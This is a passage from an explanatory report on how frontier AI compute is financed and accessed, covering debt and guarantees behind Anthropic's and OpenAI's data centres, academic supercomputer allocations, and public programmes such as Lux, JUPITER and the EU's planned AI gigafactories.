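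| Group | Amount | Interest rate | If Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US government bond rate + 1 point | Repaid first, with Broadcom covering a shortfall |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Same protection as A1 |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid last, with no help from Broadcom |

Broadcom guarantees the A1 and A2 loans but does not lend the money. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, and then pays any remaining shortfall on those loans, up to a reported $29 billion. The 2.75-point gap between the A2 and B interest rates is worth up to $660 million a year on the A2 loans. The guarantee saves at most that much, because A2 lenders also accept a lower rate in return for being repaid before B lenders.

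Separate lenders finance the buildings. Project companies at five sites raised $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. They borrowed about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, three-quarters of the $14 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for everything except the computers, so the borrowed share is close to that in the worked loan example. At Lake Mariner, one of the five, the developer TeraWulf has promised to finish the buildings. Google will pay missed rent or take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. In exchange, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. The debt still carries 7.75 per cent interest, which Epoch AI attributes to lenders' worries about construction delays and the limits on Google's promise.

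### Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio site

In August 2026, Nvidia made the largest promise of this kind. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is building a campus in Pike County, Ohio, and leasing it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia guaranteed part of the value of the first 4.25 gigawatts, in nine buildings, up to $105 billion. It also agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. In return, nearly all the chips in those buildings will be Nvidia's.

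Nvidia guaranteed what the buildings will be worth, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, although some reports, such as Outlook Business' *Nvidia Backs OpenAI's Ohio Data Centre*, describe this as a guarantee of OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI became insolvent or stopped paying, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same rent and then try to sell the site. Nvidia would pay the difference between the guaranteed value and the amount recovered. According to Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, Nvidia could also choose to take over the lease, and OpenAI would have to reimburse Nvidia for anything it paid. That right to reimbursement would be worth little if OpenAI were insolvent.

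Until a building is finished, SB Energy and its lenders carry the risk of delays and extra costs. Nvidia's risk starts when the building is ready to use. Nvidia expects its first guarantee to take effect in its financial year that begins at the end of January 2028. Its exposure will grow as more buildings open, then shrink as OpenAI pays its rent, according to a report on Nvidia's results in ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating.

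The guarantee for the first building lets the landlord sell the building with its lease and keep the right to collect from Nvidia, according to Perera (2026) in *Who Pays First*. A bank that lends to the new owner could then end up with an empty building and no claim on Nvidia. Perera found no sign that anyone has used this clause.

Nvidia first planned to guarantee all 10 gigawatts, which could have cost it $250 billion. Its shares fell 5 per cent in late July, after the Wall Street Journal reported the talks, and the companies reduced the guarantee to address investors' concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*. As of October 2026, Nvidia could owe at most $118 billion across all its guarantees and had paid nothing on any of them.

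### The argument over circular financing

Nvidia invests in OpenAI, and OpenAI rents data centres full of Nvidia chips. Critics call such deals circular financing. They argue that a supplier that helps its customers pay makes demand look stronger than it is, and will lose both its investment and its sales if the customers fail.

By autumn 2025, OpenAI had committed to spend $650 billion with Nvidia and Oracle alone, 50 times its expected revenue of $13 billion for the year, according to Wall Street Journal calculations reported by the Israeli newspaper Globes in *איך סם אלטמן רתם את עמק הסיליקון לחלום ה-AI שלו*. Nvidia had said it might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said the company had never promised to invest it all at once and would go one step at a time, as Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman concerned by possible effect of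 supply chain disruption*.

Nvidia's support for its customers has since grown. It holds $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds that buy its chips, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026). He also found that customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 before. In October they owed Nvidia $81 billion, or about 64 days of sales. A further $32 billion of Nvidia's agreements depend on neoclouds finding financing and getting their equipment running, according to Observer. Nvidia has also committed $102 billion to rent cloud services and data centres for its own research.

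Colette Kress of Nvidia replied in August that these investments carried little risk compared with the strength of demand, and the company says a lack of compute limits its partners' growth (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia can also afford large losses. It made $65.3 billion of profit in the quarter to October, so paying out the whole Ohio guarantee would cost less than two quarters' profit. It is also seeking outside money, and plans with six financial firms, including Apollo and BlackRock, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. That would make the financing less circular but spread the losses to more people if demand fell.

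Sales to final users matter more than any of these replies, because they are the only money that comes from outside the circle. By August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year, against compute bills of roughly $90 billion ($50 billion for OpenAI and $40 billion for Anthropic). That revenue covered the year's compute, which it had not done a year earlier, but it was not yet enough for the much larger commitments that fall due later. Those deals depend on revenue continuing to grow. If growth stops, Nvidia could lose on its shareholdings, unpaid invoices, guarantees and supply commitments at the same time.

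### Altman's warning and the fall in AI shares

In late 2026, the Bulgarian news site Fakti reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had warned that several chip makers were planning their production around purchases by the same few developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Altman expects demand for compute to keep rising in the long run, but says nobody can build data centres without limit.

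OpenAI's deals illustrate the overlap. According to Sowa's Polish report, *Gigant zmienia strategię. Nowa faza rozwoju*, by January 2026 OpenAI had announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 6 gigawatts of AMD chips, 10 gigawatts of its own chips made with Broadcom and 0.75 gigawatts from Cerebras, a total of almost 27 gigawatts. In August, Huang said that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030. If his figure covers every supplier, OpenAI will use less than half of what it announced by 2030, and some of the chip makers will sell far less than they planned. His figure may cover only Nvidia's systems, in which case the overlap would be smaller.

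Investors became more doubtful in the autumn. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St. Neoclouds' shares fell further. CoreWeave's dropped about 42 per cent in the month before its results on 10 November. Shares in its rival IREN, whose net debt had risen from $216 million to $4.43 billion, also lost about 42 per cent in a month. Investors worried about debt and about whether Democratic gains in the midterm elections would slow construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026). Rising bond yields also drew money away from shares.

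Demand for compute did not fall with the share prices. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reported that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25 per cent in July and another 10 per cent later in the quarter, and that its shares rose nearly 20 per cent the morning after its results. A slowdown in construction could even help neoclouds that already have chips running, because they would face less competition from new capacity. The investors' doubts were mostly about who would pay for the next round of building.

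Those doubts have already changed how neoclouds raise money. CoreWeave's finance chief ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current interest rates. The company expects customer prepayments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of its spending in 2027. But Kress told investors in November that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees" as other sources of capital became available.

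Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, because investors had lent nearly $50 billion for Anthropic's expansion before its revenue soared. The Information, introducing a panel of neocloud executives, argued that capital had become the main bottleneck. Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different borrowers. Anthropic sold shares during the slump, and its suppliers paid 5.75 per cent on most of the TPU debt because Broadcom backed it. CoreWeave pays 9.75 per cent when it borrows on its own credit.

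## How academic researchers get supercomputer time

University researchers get most of their computing free, either from a cluster on their own campus or through an allocation, which is an amount of time on a public supercomputer awarded to a research project. To get an allocation, they submit a written proposal and wait weeks or months.

### What academics have on campus

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for a few days at a time, and only 10 per cent had access to any H100s. Most relied on their university's machines, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting from a cloud company. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving one on Amazon's cloud for five years cost about $650,000.

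Two-thirds of the respondents rated their cluster three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits were much longer before conference deadlines. Forty-one per cent could not run one job across several servers on their cluster, which limits the size of model they can train.

The survey was small and shared by word of mouth and social media, but a larger study found a similar number of GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers on large general-purpose models accepted at eight leading conferences from 2022 to 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, though the true figure may be a little higher. Only about one paper in six gave a number, and 46 per cent of the first authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more GPUs than they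 reported.

Four GPUs are enough for experiments on small models. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, would take 18 days on four A100s, and that training a version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 32 days on eight H100s.

Larger universities also run campus clusters for all their departments. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) reports that these typically have a few hundred to a few thousand servers, not all with GPUs. Researchers who need more computing power have to apply for time on a national supercomputer.

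### Applying to the US Department of Energy

The largest American allocations come from INCITE, a Department of Energy programme. It awards up to 60 per cent of the time on two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Aurora at Argonne. Researchers from any country can apply. Companies can too, but they pay the full cost if they want to keep their results private.

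The INCITE call for 2027 opened on 8 April 2026 and closed on 15 June. Applicants have to justify the number of node-hours they request (a node-hour is the use of one server for one hour), so the programme encourages them to get a small amount of trial time first and measure how well their software runs. Panels of outside scientists judge the research, while staff at the two laboratories check that the project can use the machine effectively. A committee of laboratory managers makes the final choice, giving the most weight to potential impact. INCITE planned to announce the awards in November, for use from January, more than six months after applications closed.

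Before the winners can begin, their institutions must sign a user agreement. The researchers then submit jobs to a queue, and a program called a scheduler starts each job when enough nodes are free. Projects can last up to three years, but reviewers check each year whether the team has met its milestones. INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions* rules out extensions beyond the approved term, so a team that needs more time has to submit a new proposal.

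INCITE (2025) accepted 75 of 143 proposals for 2026, or 52 per cent. Applicants had asked for more than 141 million node-hours. Two years earlier, it accepted 75 of 108 proposals, or 69 per cent, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*.

INCITE awards on Aurora and Frontier are normally 500,000 to 2 million node-hours per machine. For 2026, a nuclear physics project received 1.2 million on Aurora and 1 million on Frontier (INCITE, 2026). The programme also supports AI training, and gave a University of Michigan project 1 million node-hours on Aurora to build models of materials. A second Department of Energy programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, awards another 10 to 30 per cent of the time on these machines, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

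### Applying to EuroHPC

EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, allocates time on machines such as JUPITER in Germany and LUMI in Finland. Its separate call for AI research, *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), is always open, with six cut-off dates in 2026. After each one, technical staff check whether the project suits the machine, and outside experts score its excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan. EuroHPC makes awards in the order that proposals arrived, so a good proposal submitted late may get no hours. Successful applicants can start within a month of the cut-off and have six months to use their time.

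Larger requests take longer. IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*, a guide from a Czech supercomputing centre, gives the promised waits:

| Programme | Deadlines | Promised wait for a decision | Time to use the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Six a year | 1 month | 6 months |
| EuroHPC Regular Access | Two a year | 4 months | 12 months |
| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | Two a year | 6 months | 12 months |
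| INCITE, for comparison | One a year | About 5 months | 12 months, renewable |

The actual wait can be slightly longer. The spring 2026 deadline for Extreme Scale was 4 May, and EuroHPC JU announced on 17 November that it had approved the eighth round of winners. If that was the spring round, applicants waited about six and a half months.

By November 2024, EuroHPC JU had awarded 63 million node-hours to 75 Extreme Scale projects, an average of about 840,000 each, and 26 million to 189 Regular Access projects, an average of about 140,000 each. The 25 projects in an earlier version of the AI route averaged only 40,000 each. A year later, the total across all routes had passed 145 million node-hours and 2,334 projects, according to EuroHPC JU's *Five Years of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2025).

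These totals do not include rejected proposals, so they do not show the success rate. The Next Web reported that four of 94 applicants won a 2024 competition for AI startups. The winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours. The 4 per cent success rate is a poor guide to ordinary academic calls, where the awards are much smaller.

Small companies now get quicker answers to requests for supercomputer time than scientists do. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, a startup can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days.

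### Donated chips and cloud credits

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the US National Science Foundation, combines public machines with donations from companies. It began as a pilot in January 2024. According to Dahan (2026), *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, researchers can submit a proposal of up to three pages at any time, and reviewers meet about once a month. A committee with members from every organisation that supplies computing then matches successful projects to machines, sometimes changing the amount of computing they receive. Applicants hear back within three months. Successful applicants then spend one to three weeks getting set up and must finish within 12 months.

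The public machines in the pilot are modest. Dahan lists five with H100s or the closely related GH200, with 1,360 of these chips in total. Early in the programme, *The NAIRR Pilot*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimated that all the computing on offer was equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. AI projects had been allotted only part of this computing time, enough for roughly 3.2×10^24 FLOP.

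The neocloud Voltage Park added one million H100-hours to the NAIRR Pilot, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). Renting that much time at one-year contract prices would have cost $1.7 million in October 2025 and about $2.7 million a year later, so such gifts became more expensive as the shortage worsened. In January 2026, Dahan listed the cloud offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause", without giving a reason. Microsoft's and Voltage Park's were still open.

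Companies also give academics credits. *After the Award* (2026) lists programmes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Google Cloud credits that Stanford distributes. Researchers can use Google's credits to rent accelerators. The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes mostly give access to finished models, which researchers can study or use in their research, but do not provide chips for training new ones.

A group with neither credits nor an allocation pays the public price. *AquiLLM* (2026) found in September 2026 that specialist providers charged $2 to $3.50 for an H100-hour and hyperscalers $7 to $11. One million H100-hours would cost between $2 million and $11 million, not including storage and staff.

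Most public computing time also goes to universities that already have the most resources. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group, used about three-quarters of the computing time on the National Science Foundation's shared machines from 2014 to 2023. The award that funds ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on those machines, ends in 2027, while NAIRR is becoming permanent. In September 2026 the foundation gave $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. The money pays for coordination, a website and user support, not a large cluster.

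### How far an allocation goes

The formula for training compute shows what a gift like Voltage Park's could train. At 35 per cent utilisation:

10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89×10^14 FLOP per second × 0.35 ≈ 1.2×10^24 FLOP

The example run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would need about 400 such awards. The next table shows the same calculation for three other allocations, with each Frontier node counted as four AMD accelerators and each node of the Spanish machine MareNostrum 5 as four H100s.

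| Allocation | Size | Training compute | Number needed for 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | 1 million H100-hours | 1.2×10^24 | 400 |
| Top of INCITE's normal range on Frontier | 2 million node-hours | 3.9×10^24 | 130 |
| Basque language model, MareNostrum 5 | 129,621 node-hours | 6.5×10^23 | 770 |
| OpenEuroLLM, four EuroHPC machines | 10 million GPU-hours | At most 1.2×10^25 | At least 40 |

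The Basque award, described in EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*, is equivalent to about 120 H100s running continuously for six months. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build language models for Europe, received its hours in December 2025, according to AI Sweden (2025). Its H100-equivalent figure is an upper limit because two of its four machines, LUMI and Leonardo, have slower chips than the H100.

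Collecting awards from many programmes would not give researchers enough compute for one large training run, because the hours come on different machines in different years. Even simultaneous awards would require low-communication training methods, which developers have tried only on much smaller models.

Even a whole public machine would be too small to train a frontier model. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200s, each containing a GPU with about the same peak speed as an H100. The counts for the other two machines come from State of AI's *Compute Index*.

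| Machine | Accelerators | Time for 5×10^26 FLOP with no other users |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 8.4 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 4.3 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | 23,536 | 1.9 years |

On the same basis, Colossus 2 would need 11 days.

### Models trained on public machines

Academic groups have trained several notable language models this way. The first very large one was BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model released in July 2022 by BigScience, an international research collaboration coordinated by the company Hugging Face. It was trained on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris with an allocation from GENCI, the French agency that awards national computing time (*BLOOM*, 2022). Training used 384 A100s for about three and a half months, or roughly a million GPU-hours, and the organisers valued the grant at about €3 million. BLOOM covered 46 human languages and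 performed about as well in English as the original GPT-3, which was then two years old. The run took about 4×10^23 FLOP, while GPT-4, released eight months later, took about 50 times as much.

In 2024 the non-profit Allen Institute for AI used a public supercomputer, LUMI, to supplement a rented commercial cluster. It trained its first OLMo model, which has 7 billion parameters, once on up to 1,024 AMD accelerators on LUMI and once on 216 Nvidia A100s on the rented cluster. The two versions scored almost the same, and about as well as Meta's Llama 2 of that size. The institute published the training data and code as well as the model, which commercial developers rarely do.

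Apertus is the largest of these runs. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre trained it on Alps and released it in September 2025, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the larger version took 6.74×10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours. Renting that much H100 time would have cost about $10 million at October 2025 prices. Its developers reported that it came close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Grok 4, released two months earlier, took about 74 times as much compute as the larger version of Apertus.

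The Apertus figures work out at 1.1×10^24 FLOP per million GPU-hours, slightly below the 1.2×10^24 that the formula above gives. But the 6 million hours leave out failures and downtime. The developers estimate that a repeat would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips once the system was running smoothly, or almost 9 million GPU-hours. That would lower utilisation from 32 per cent to about 21 per cent. If academic runs achieve only 21 per cent, the example run would need about 660 awards of a million hours instead of 400.

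Some of the lost time was spent adapting a machine built for other work. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how engineers had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilise the network before Alps could run such a job reliably.

The successor, Apertus 1.5, came out in October 2026. Its developers continued training the existing models instead of starting again, and added images and reasoning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours for the logged training runs, including 1.5 million for the 70-billion-parameter model. The project received 9 million GPU-hours in total. Building on an earlier model let the team improve it in a third of the hours, but doing so also keeps the model at the size chosen for the first run.

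Europe has since planned a larger model. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) announced that a group led by the Italian company Domyn would build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters. The rules required a private company to lead the project and allowed universities only as partners. The prize is up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's computing for a year, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. On JUPITER, that share is about 590 accelerators, and the other machines might add half as much again. Together they could do about 10^25 FLOP in the year. At six FLOP per parameter per token, that is enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 4 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of what Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. The consortium could train on more tokens with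 the same computing if its model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent models do.

### Why the rules prevent very large runs

Yearly allocation cycles are one of three kinds of rule that make it hard to do a long run on a public machine. INCITE awards time for a calendar year and reviews each project before granting a second. An academic team has to estimate its needs in June for a run the following year, while a frontier developer can start a run when its chips and data are ready. If the team's plans change or the model fails halfway, the next regular chance to request a large amount of time may be months away.

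Shared queues are another obstacle. Most supercomputers run many jobs at once, and a job that needs thousands of chips has to wait until that many are free at the same time. The scheduler may leave chips idle while it collects enough of them. An operator can avoid this by reserving part of the machine, but that leaves fewer chips for everyone else until the reservation ends.

Job length limits cause further delay. Shared machines typically stop any job after a day or two. A training program can save a checkpoint and rejoin the queue, but a 90-day run with a 24-hour limit has to do so about 90 times. If it waits six hours each time, the run takes 25 per cent longer.

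Operators keep these rules because the public paid for the machines to serve many sciences. Frontier's 2026 projects include studies of HIV, fusion reactors and jet engines. Short jobs let staff repair and update the machine without losing weeks of someone's work, and they let new users start. Annual reviews let a programme take time away from a project that is not using it well. A run that used all of Alps for more than four years would shut out every other Swiss scientist who depends on it.

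Governments can relax the usual allocation rules for a model they want. Apertus used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 chips in Alps, and OpenEuroLLM was the first AI project to get "strategic access" to several EuroHPC machines at once. Such exceptions can give one project perhaps ten times the hours of an ordinary award.

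## What governments build and underwrite

Even with an exception to the allocation rules, a project can use at most a whole machine, and Europe's most powerful AI machine, JUPITER, has about 24,000 accelerators. A state that wants to host a larger training run has to get a larger machine built. It can buy one, share the cost with other states or a company, or reduce the costs or risks for companies that build one.

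### Ways for a state to pay

| Method | What the state pays | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | The full price, then running costs | All the computing time |
| Joint undertaking | A share of the price, with other states paying the rest | A share of the time |
| Partnership with a supplier | Part of the price, usually plus a building and staff | Part of the time |
| Guaranteed purchase | A regular fee once the machine works | A reserved share of the time |
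| Loan guarantee | Nothing, unless the borrower defaults | A machine that private lenders finance |
| Tax relief | Lost or delayed tax revenue | More private building |
| Public land and faster permits | Little cash | An earlier opening |

Britain bought Isambard-AI outright for about £225 million. JUPITER cost about €500 million, of which EuroHPC paid half and the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC is buying more machines this way. In March 2026 it invited bids for a Dutch AI supercomputer that it will own.

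A loan guarantee lowers the borrower's interest rate. The neocloud in the earlier example borrowed $750 million over five years at 9 per cent. If a state guarantee brought the rate down to 5.75 per cent, as Broadcom's did for most of the debt on Anthropic's TPUs, the yearly payment would fall from $193 million to $177 million and the debt-service cover would rise from 1.24 to 1.36, just enough to satisfy CoreWeave's lenders. The state would lose money only if the neocloud failed, which is most likely when rents are falling and the chips are worth least.

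Tax relief lowers the cost of a cluster only slightly. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full price of new equipment from their taxable profit in the first year. At a 21 per cent tax rate, deducting the $3.5 billion of hardware in a cluster of 100,000 H100s saves $735 million in that year. At 9 per cent interest, getting the saving at once instead of in five equal yearly parts is worth about $100 million, or 3 per cent of the hardware's price. A neocloud with no taxable profit gains nothing at first.

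Faster permits can be worth more than the tax relief if the chips and power are ready. The same cluster would earn about $175 million a month at $2.40 per GPU-hour, so opening one month earlier would more than match the relief. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, and an executive order directed agencies to speed up permits for large ones.

### American partnerships and the Genesis Mission

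The Department of Energy now shares the cost of some machines with the companies that supply them. Its *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025) introduced Lux, which AMD helped pay for, and Discovery, which the department is buying in the traditional way and expects in 2028. Public and private investment in the two totals more than $1 billion.

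Lux has a little over 4,000 AMD GPUs, equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. OLCF, the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that operates it, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, half to government research and half to paying users. AMD uses some of the paid half for its own development and testing and offers some to other partners, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for six months. The government therefore gets a machine sooner and for less money, but gives up half of its capacity. The example run of 5×10^26 FLOP would take about four and a half years even on the whole of Lux.

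A day after announcing Lux, the department promised two larger machines at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. According to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), one, Equinox, would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and arrive in 2026, and the other, Solstice, would have 100,000. Solstice would be as large as the cluster reported for GPT-6 Astra and could finish the example run in about 67 days. The announcement gave no price or opening date for Solstice.

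Nine months later, Argonne was still looking for the money. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reported that the laboratory had asked companies and universities how they might help build and use a centre with 100,000 GPUs. Argonne expected private investors to put in at least $6 billion over the first 18 months. The centre is probably Solstice under another name, since the size, laboratory and chip supplier are the same. The sum is plausible, because at Epoch AI's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, the computing hardware for 100,000 Blackwells would cost about $6.8 billion.

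These machines belong to the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, put its size at $5 billion. The mission received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Partners contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology, so not all of the support is public cash. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, also noted reports that the department was diverting other research funds to the mission, a claim the mission's head, Darío Gil, disputed.

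Lux's first projects are designing fusion power plants, developing materials and forecasting river levels. They need many modest computing jobs, so the mission can succeed without training a frontier model.

### From decision to first use

Lux shows how long a fast public project takes:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | AMD launches the MI355X, the chip in Lux |
| October 2025 | The Department of Energy announces Lux for "early 2026" |
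| Summer 2026 | Lux is still under construction, and StorageReview reports that the first projects should start in October |
| November 2026 | Lux enters the list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers at number 14 and opens to scientists |

Lux opened almost 13 months after it was announced, as TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* confirmed. By then its chips, which compete with Nvidia's Blackwell, were 17 months old, and Nvidia was already shipping Rubin.

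Traditional procurement is much slower. EuroHPC chose a German laboratory to host JUPITER in June 2022, signed the contract in October 2023 and opened the machine in September 2025. JUPITER uses Hopper chips, which Blackwell had already replaced by then. Performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so three-year-old chips bought at three-year-old prices provide less than a third of the computing that the same budget would buy with current chips.

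A public buyer can avoid this by ordering a chip that does not exist yet. Oak Ridge's Discovery supercomputer will use a future AMD accelerator, but the lab asked for bids in 2024 and will wait until 2028 for the machine. In that time, a private developer could build a cluster, train models on it and replace part of it.

### Europe's gigafactories

EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers and oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine an AI machine with support for companies and researchers. The European commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in November that some of these were running and others under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*. The next French machine, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027.

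The planned AI gigafactories are several times larger, and companies will own them. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets out two sizes:

| | Medium (4 planned) | Large (3 planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money for the opening phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for expansion, if the next budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
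| Time for the example run at opening size | 22 months | 14 months |
| Time for the example run at full size | 7 months | 5½ months |

The run times assume 35 per cent utilisation and no other users. At their minimum full size, the seven sites together would have 600,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity in November 2026.

National governments must at least match the EU's money. They and the EU promise to buy computing time at an agreed price for five years rather than pay for construction. The five years start when a site passes a technical audit, no more than 18 months after the contract. The company can show that promise to its lenders, but it has to raise the construction money first and bears the risk of delay.

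The EU will pay a large gigafactory up to €1 billion, but no more than 17 per cent of what the site spends on computing hardware. To receive the full amount, a site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on hardware. EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole site will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion, so a site near that minimum would receive less than €1 billion.

Most of the public money is not yet available. The Commission advertises €30 billion, two-thirds of it private. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion from the EU is firm, with a similar amount expected from member states. The rest of the public money depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the Commission halved its original plan for €20 billion of public support.

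The schedule has slipped several times. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the plan in February 2025, and the call for bids opened in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. By late October nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders often wait until the last days, so that alone proves little. EuroHPC JU has since moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments can finish their budgets. On 5 November it still listed 3 December as the deadline for large sites, but El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports an extension to 30 December.

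The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027. If the winners sign contracts by mid-2027 and take the full 18 months, the first sites will open around the end of 2028, nearly four years after the announcement.

Virkkunen called the latest delay very regrettable, but said that 77 projects had expressed interest when the Commission expected four or five, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Three participants quoted in Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* doubted that many European companies would rent chips to train their own models, and did not want to rely on money that the EU had not approved. They also objected to a rule dividing computing equally between training and use, because they expect 70 per cent of demand to come from use. That rule is narrower than they implied, because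 the tender fixes a mix of services only for the time that governments buy.

Public buyers cannot count on using a whole site either. For very large training jobs, the tender asks operators to provide a single undivided block of chips only on a "best-efforts basis". One Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, says its data centre near Prague will open even if it loses the competition, so in its case the subsidy may buy public access to a machine that would exist anyway.

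### Britain, India and Canada

Britain's AI Research Resource is a group of public machines, of which Isambard-AI is the largest. The government chose Bristol as its host in September 2023 and opened the full machine in July 2025. That month it published a plan to expand the resource 20-fold by 2030. If the government counts computing power as it did for Isambard-AI, the target is roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, similar to one large gigafactory.

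India subsidises GPU rental instead of buying machines. In March 2024 its cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion, for a national AI programme, part of it for computing. Private cloud companies list their chips with the programme, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the price for approved users. By late 2025 the companies had offered about 38,000 GPUs. This got chips to users quickly, but the chips belong to many owners and do not form one cluster.

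In 2024, Canada budgeted C$2 billion for computing. The plan included up to C$700 million to help companies build data centres, up to C$1 billion for public machines and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing.

Large parts of these programmes exist only on paper:

| Programme | Size | Money | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, US | About 10,000 H100-equivalents | Committed by the government and AMD | Running |
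| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 accelerators | Paid | Running |
| JUPITER, EU and Germany | About 24,000 H100-equivalents | Paid | Running |
| Discovery, US | GPU count not announced | Contract awarded | Due in 2028 |
| Argonne's large centre, US | 100,000 GPUs | Private investors sought in July | Announced |
| Gigafactories, EU | At least 600,000 H100-equivalents in total | About €1 billion firm from the EU, to be matched by states | Open for bids |
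| Expanded AI Research Resource, Britain | Perhaps 110,000 H100-equivalents | Partly funded | Planned for 2030 |

### A pooled national or international project

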